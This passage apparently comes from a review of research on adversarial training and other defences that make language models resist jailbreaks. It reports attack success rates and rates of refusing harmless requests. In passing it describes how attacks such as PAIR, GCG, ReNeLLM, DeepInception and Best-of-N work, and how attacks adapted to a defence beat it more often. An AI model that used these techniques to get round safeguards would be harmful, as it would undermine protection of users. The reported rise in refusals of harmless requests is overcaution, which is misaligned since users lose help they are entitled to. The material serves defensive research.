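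Every test used unseen topics and styles, so the results don't show how much weaker the protection was against these than against seen ones. Attack success rates varied much more between styles than between topics, so new styles are probably a greater danger than new topics. At least one held-out style wasn't entirely new, because it comes from ReNeLLM, a method that hides a request inside another task, and the training set included two other ReNeLLM styles.

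Training had little effect on how often three of the four models refused harmless requests that sounded risky. The exception was Llama-3.1-70B, the safest of the four, which refused more than 20% of these requests after training on close to 4,000 examples.

### Thirty examples and six unseen attacks

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer examples and left the model's own parameters unchanged. Language models contain hundreds of attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. AttentionSwitch picks 20% of the heads and learns to multiply each one's output by a factor between 0.2 and 5 that depends on the text. It learns on the order of 10,000 numbers, in models with billions of parameters.

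Half of the training examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and half paired harmless requests with ordinary answers. The harmful requests were split equally among plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and GCG attacks, so the smaller training set of 30 examples had only five of each. Obidov and colleagues then tested five models against these three types and six others. The table gives average attack success rates, calculated from their results for each attack.

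| | No defence | 30 examples | 120 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seen types | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Six unseen types | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| PAIR, one of the unseen types | 51% | 8% | 2% |
| Risky-sounding harmless requests refused | 8.6% | 10.1% | 13.0% |

Protection was at least as strong against the unseen jailbreak types as against the seen ones. However, five of the six unseen types, like GCG, use a model's gradients to search for text that makes it comply. The sixth, PAIR, works quite differently, with one language model repeatedly rewriting a prompt to get past another, so its row is the best evidence of transfer.

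Some of the attacks seen in training were harder to stop. Human-written jailbreaks still worked more than a quarter of the time on DeepSeek-7B and OpenChat-3.5 after the models were trained on 30 examples.

The training method also mattered. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples stopped about 96% of attacks, nearly the same as AttentionSwitch, but the fine-tuned models helpfully answered only 25% of ordinary harmless requests, compared with 98% for AttentionSwitch. With so few examples, a model that can change all its parameters may learn to refuse most requests.

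### Training on likely prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, provide the clearest test of which examples give the most protection. They note that a model may refuse an elaborate, optimised attack but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it, and they attribute this to training sets that cover too little of what people might naturally write.

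Their explanation depends on the quantity

q(x | y),

the probability of a prompt x in natural text, given that the response to it is a particular harmful text y. A prompt is "likely" in this sense if it would be a natural lead-in to the harmful response. By contrast, a string of symbols that GCG finds for one model may work very well on that model, but it almost never comes before a harmful response in ordinary text.

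Hu and colleagues expect likely prompts to matter more for generalisation because different models learn from much of the same text. A prompt that naturally leads to a harmful response should therefore work on many models, while an optimised string exploits a quirk of one model. They found that likely prompts made for Llama-3-8B transferred to five other models much better than GCG's strings. By this argument, developers who can train on only a few prompts should use those that represent the largest share of natural ways to draw out harmful responses.

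They produced such prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. They gave it a harmful response and had it fill in prompts that might have come before it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, then ranked them by how strongly each led the model they wanted to protect towards the harmful response. During training, they also attacked the prompts' word embeddings directly. The next table shows robustness (100% minus the attack success rate) to new prompts from the same generator.

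| Training prompts for each behaviour | Total | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 16 most likely | 1,600 | 78% |
| 16 least likely | 1,600 | 39% |
| 1 likely | 100 | 46% |

One hundred well-chosen prompts protected the model better than 1,600 poorly chosen ones. Hu and colleagues compared the two sets of 16 using models that answered harmless requests equally often, so over-refusal doesn't explain the difference between them.

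The experiment tests only part of their explanation, however. By Bayes' rule, q(x | y) is proportional to

q(y | x) × q(x),

which is how often the prompt leads to the harmful response, multiplied by how common the prompt is. The ranking used a version of the first factor, measured on the model itself. The same diffusion model wrote both sets of prompts, so the ineffective ones may have been just as natural. The result shows that it is better to train on prompts that work than on prompts that fail. Gupta and colleagues relied on the same idea when they discarded prompts that never produced a harmful response.

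Weaker evidence suggests that natural wording also matters. The diffusion-generated attack succeeded 77% of the time against MixAT, an earlier method that trains on optimised attacks including GCG, and 32% of the time against the full method of Hu and colleagues. The two methods differ in other ways, so the wording of the prompts may not account for the whole gap.

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on what training with generated prompts can miss:

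|loss on natural prompts − loss on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε.

Both losses are averages, and M is the maximum magnitude of the loss. The term ε measures how far the generator's prompts differ from natural ones, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 0.2. But ε is unknown in practice, and keeping only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000 changes the distribution. The bound also limits only the average loss, so it doesn't rule out a single prompt that works, which is all an attacker needs.

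### Where the protection ran out

New prompts from the same generator still count as a seen type of attack, even when they concern new behaviours. The table below shows how training on them affected other attacks on Llama-3-8B. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request, with changes such as scrambled words and random capitals. The last column gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

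| Training | Diffusion-generated | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 39% | 30% | 99% | 66% |
| Likely prompts only | 23% | 20% | 13% | 88% | 54% |
| Embedding attacks on a fixed set of prompts | 88% | 4% | 13% | 0% | 46% |
| Both | 32% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 46% |

Training on likely prompts alone cut GCG's success by about half and PAIR's by more than half, but it hardly affected Best-of-N. Best-of-N uses scrambled text, which is rare in natural writing, so a generator of natural prompts would seldom produce it. Training with embedding attacks stopped Best-of-N completely but left the model vulnerable to natural prompts.

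The combination did reasonably well on every attack, but at least one attack succeeded on 36% of the harmful requests, and the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that sounded risky. Its 32% is also worse than the 22% implied by the previous experiment, apparently because the version in that experiment refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

### Checking a draft answer

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, changed the form of the response instead of focusing on the prompts. Their model drafts a short summary of its intended answer, checks the draft against a safety policy, and then answers or refuses. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. A jailbreak can disguise a harmful request as, for example, a scene from a spy novel, but the draft may still plainly contain the dangerous information. If so, the check could work whatever the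 disguise.

The full dataset has 80,426 examples and combines WildJailbreak with prompts made by three jailbreak methods: PAIR, PAP (which uses persuasion) and GPTFuzzer (which varies human-written templates). More than half of the examples are harmless, and many of these imitate the style of a jailbreak. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound risky, Llama-3.1-8B gave acceptable answers 97.2% of the time after training on the full dataset, up from 93.6%.

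Cao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on random subsets and found that 500 examples protected it about as well as the full dataset did. They went through the small subsets 15 times and the full dataset twice, but training on a small subset still used far fewer examples in total, counting repeats.

This is strong evidence that a small random set can work, but weak evidence about unseen attacks. A random set of 500 would contain about 46 PAIR examples and 55 PAP examples, and the test included both methods. The only unseen jailbreak was DeepInception, which nests a request inside several layers of fiction. It is also one of the easiest to stop, since ordinary safety training on WildJailbreak reduced its success rate from 28.8% to 3.2%.

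### Diverse attacks or a better form of response?

In larger training sets, Cao and colleagues varied both the form of the response and the range of attacks. The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-7B, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses. None of the training sets was made using TAP, ReNeLLM or DeepInception, and only the last was made using GPTFuzzer.

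| Training data | Examples | TAP | ReNeLLM | DeepInception | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | 73.8% | 28.8% | 62.9% |
| WildJailbreak, ordinary responses | 262,000 | 52.1% | 24.3% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| WildJailbreak, draft and check | 63,000 | 21.1% | 7.3% | 0.6% | 24.9% |
| All four sources, draft and check | 80,000 | 9.9% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% |

Changing the form of the responses lowered TAP's success rate by 31 points, and adding more types of attack lowered it by another 11, so the form seems to matter more. But the new responses also came from different models and were filtered more strictly, which may explain some of the 31-point drop. GPTFuzzer also succeeded far more often against the model that drafts and checks than against the one trained on ordinary responses, until GPTFuzzer examples were added to the training data.

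A more controlled comparison used the same 80,000 prompts to train two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One checked the prompt against the safety policy, and the other drafted an answer and checked the draft. PAIR prompts succeeded 15.3% of the time against the first version and 10.2% against the second, as judged by Llama Guard. For PAP, the figures were 4.5% and 3.2%. Drafting an answer therefore lowered the success rates by 5.1 and 1.3 points, much less than the 31-point difference on TAP. Some of that difference may come from having the model reason about safety at all, which also helped the reasoning models trained on STAR-1. Since the training data included PAIR and PAP, the comparison can't show whether drafting helps more against unseen attacks.

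The evidence for diversity is confounded because the set with more attack types also had about 17,000 more examples. It also included PAIR, which, like TAP, uses one language model to refine prompts against another, so the improvement on TAP may come more from this similarity than from diversity in general.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of attack styles (1 to 12) and topic groups (1 to 6) separately from the amount of training data. More variety sometimes reduced attack success, but not significantly, and the amount of data had a stronger effect. However, most of their attack styles are fixed templates, and adding templates may teach a model less than adding a different method of attack.

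The choice of prompts can matter even when the form of the response stays the same. Hu and colleagues always trained the model to refuse, yet robustness rose from 46% with one likely prompt per behaviour to 78% with 16. All the prompts came from one generator, so the result is stronger evidence for varying prompts within a type of attack than across types.

These comparisons suggest that the form of the response matters more than the number of attack types, at least for models that can reason before they answer. Adding attack types seems to help most when a new attack resembles one of them.

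### When the attacker adapts

Cao and colleagues tested PAIR in two ways. They first used prompts that PAIR had developed against GPT-4o-mini, then ran PAIR directly against the defended model. PAIR was in the training data, so the comparison shows the effect of adapting an attack to the model, separate from the effect of using an unseen attack type. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate measured by Llama Guard was 10.2% with the borrowed prompts and 30.4% with the adapted ones. The HarmBench classifier gave lower rates, 3.8% and 9.9%, but a similar relative increase. A familiar attack can therefore become about three times as successful when the attacker searches for prompts against the defended model itself, although the increase was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B.

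A standard search is still a limited form of adaptation, because it doesn't use information about how the defence works. When Cao and colleagues tailored the borrowed PAIR prompts to their own defence, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.2% to 21.7%. Tailoring the other attacks they tried made little difference. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks that overcame defences trained on fixed attacks.

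AttentionSwitch also gave less protection when attacks were adapted to the defended models. With 30 training examples, fixed PAIR prompts succeeded about 8% of the time on average, while PAIR run against the defended models succeeded about 18% of the time. Adaptation may not explain the whole increase, because the adaptive test also used a different training set, which contained plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks. The defence still helped, since PAIR succeeded 51% of the time on the undefended models. Results varied widely by model. GCG run against the defended model succeeded on 1.7% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 28.5% to DeepSeek-7B.
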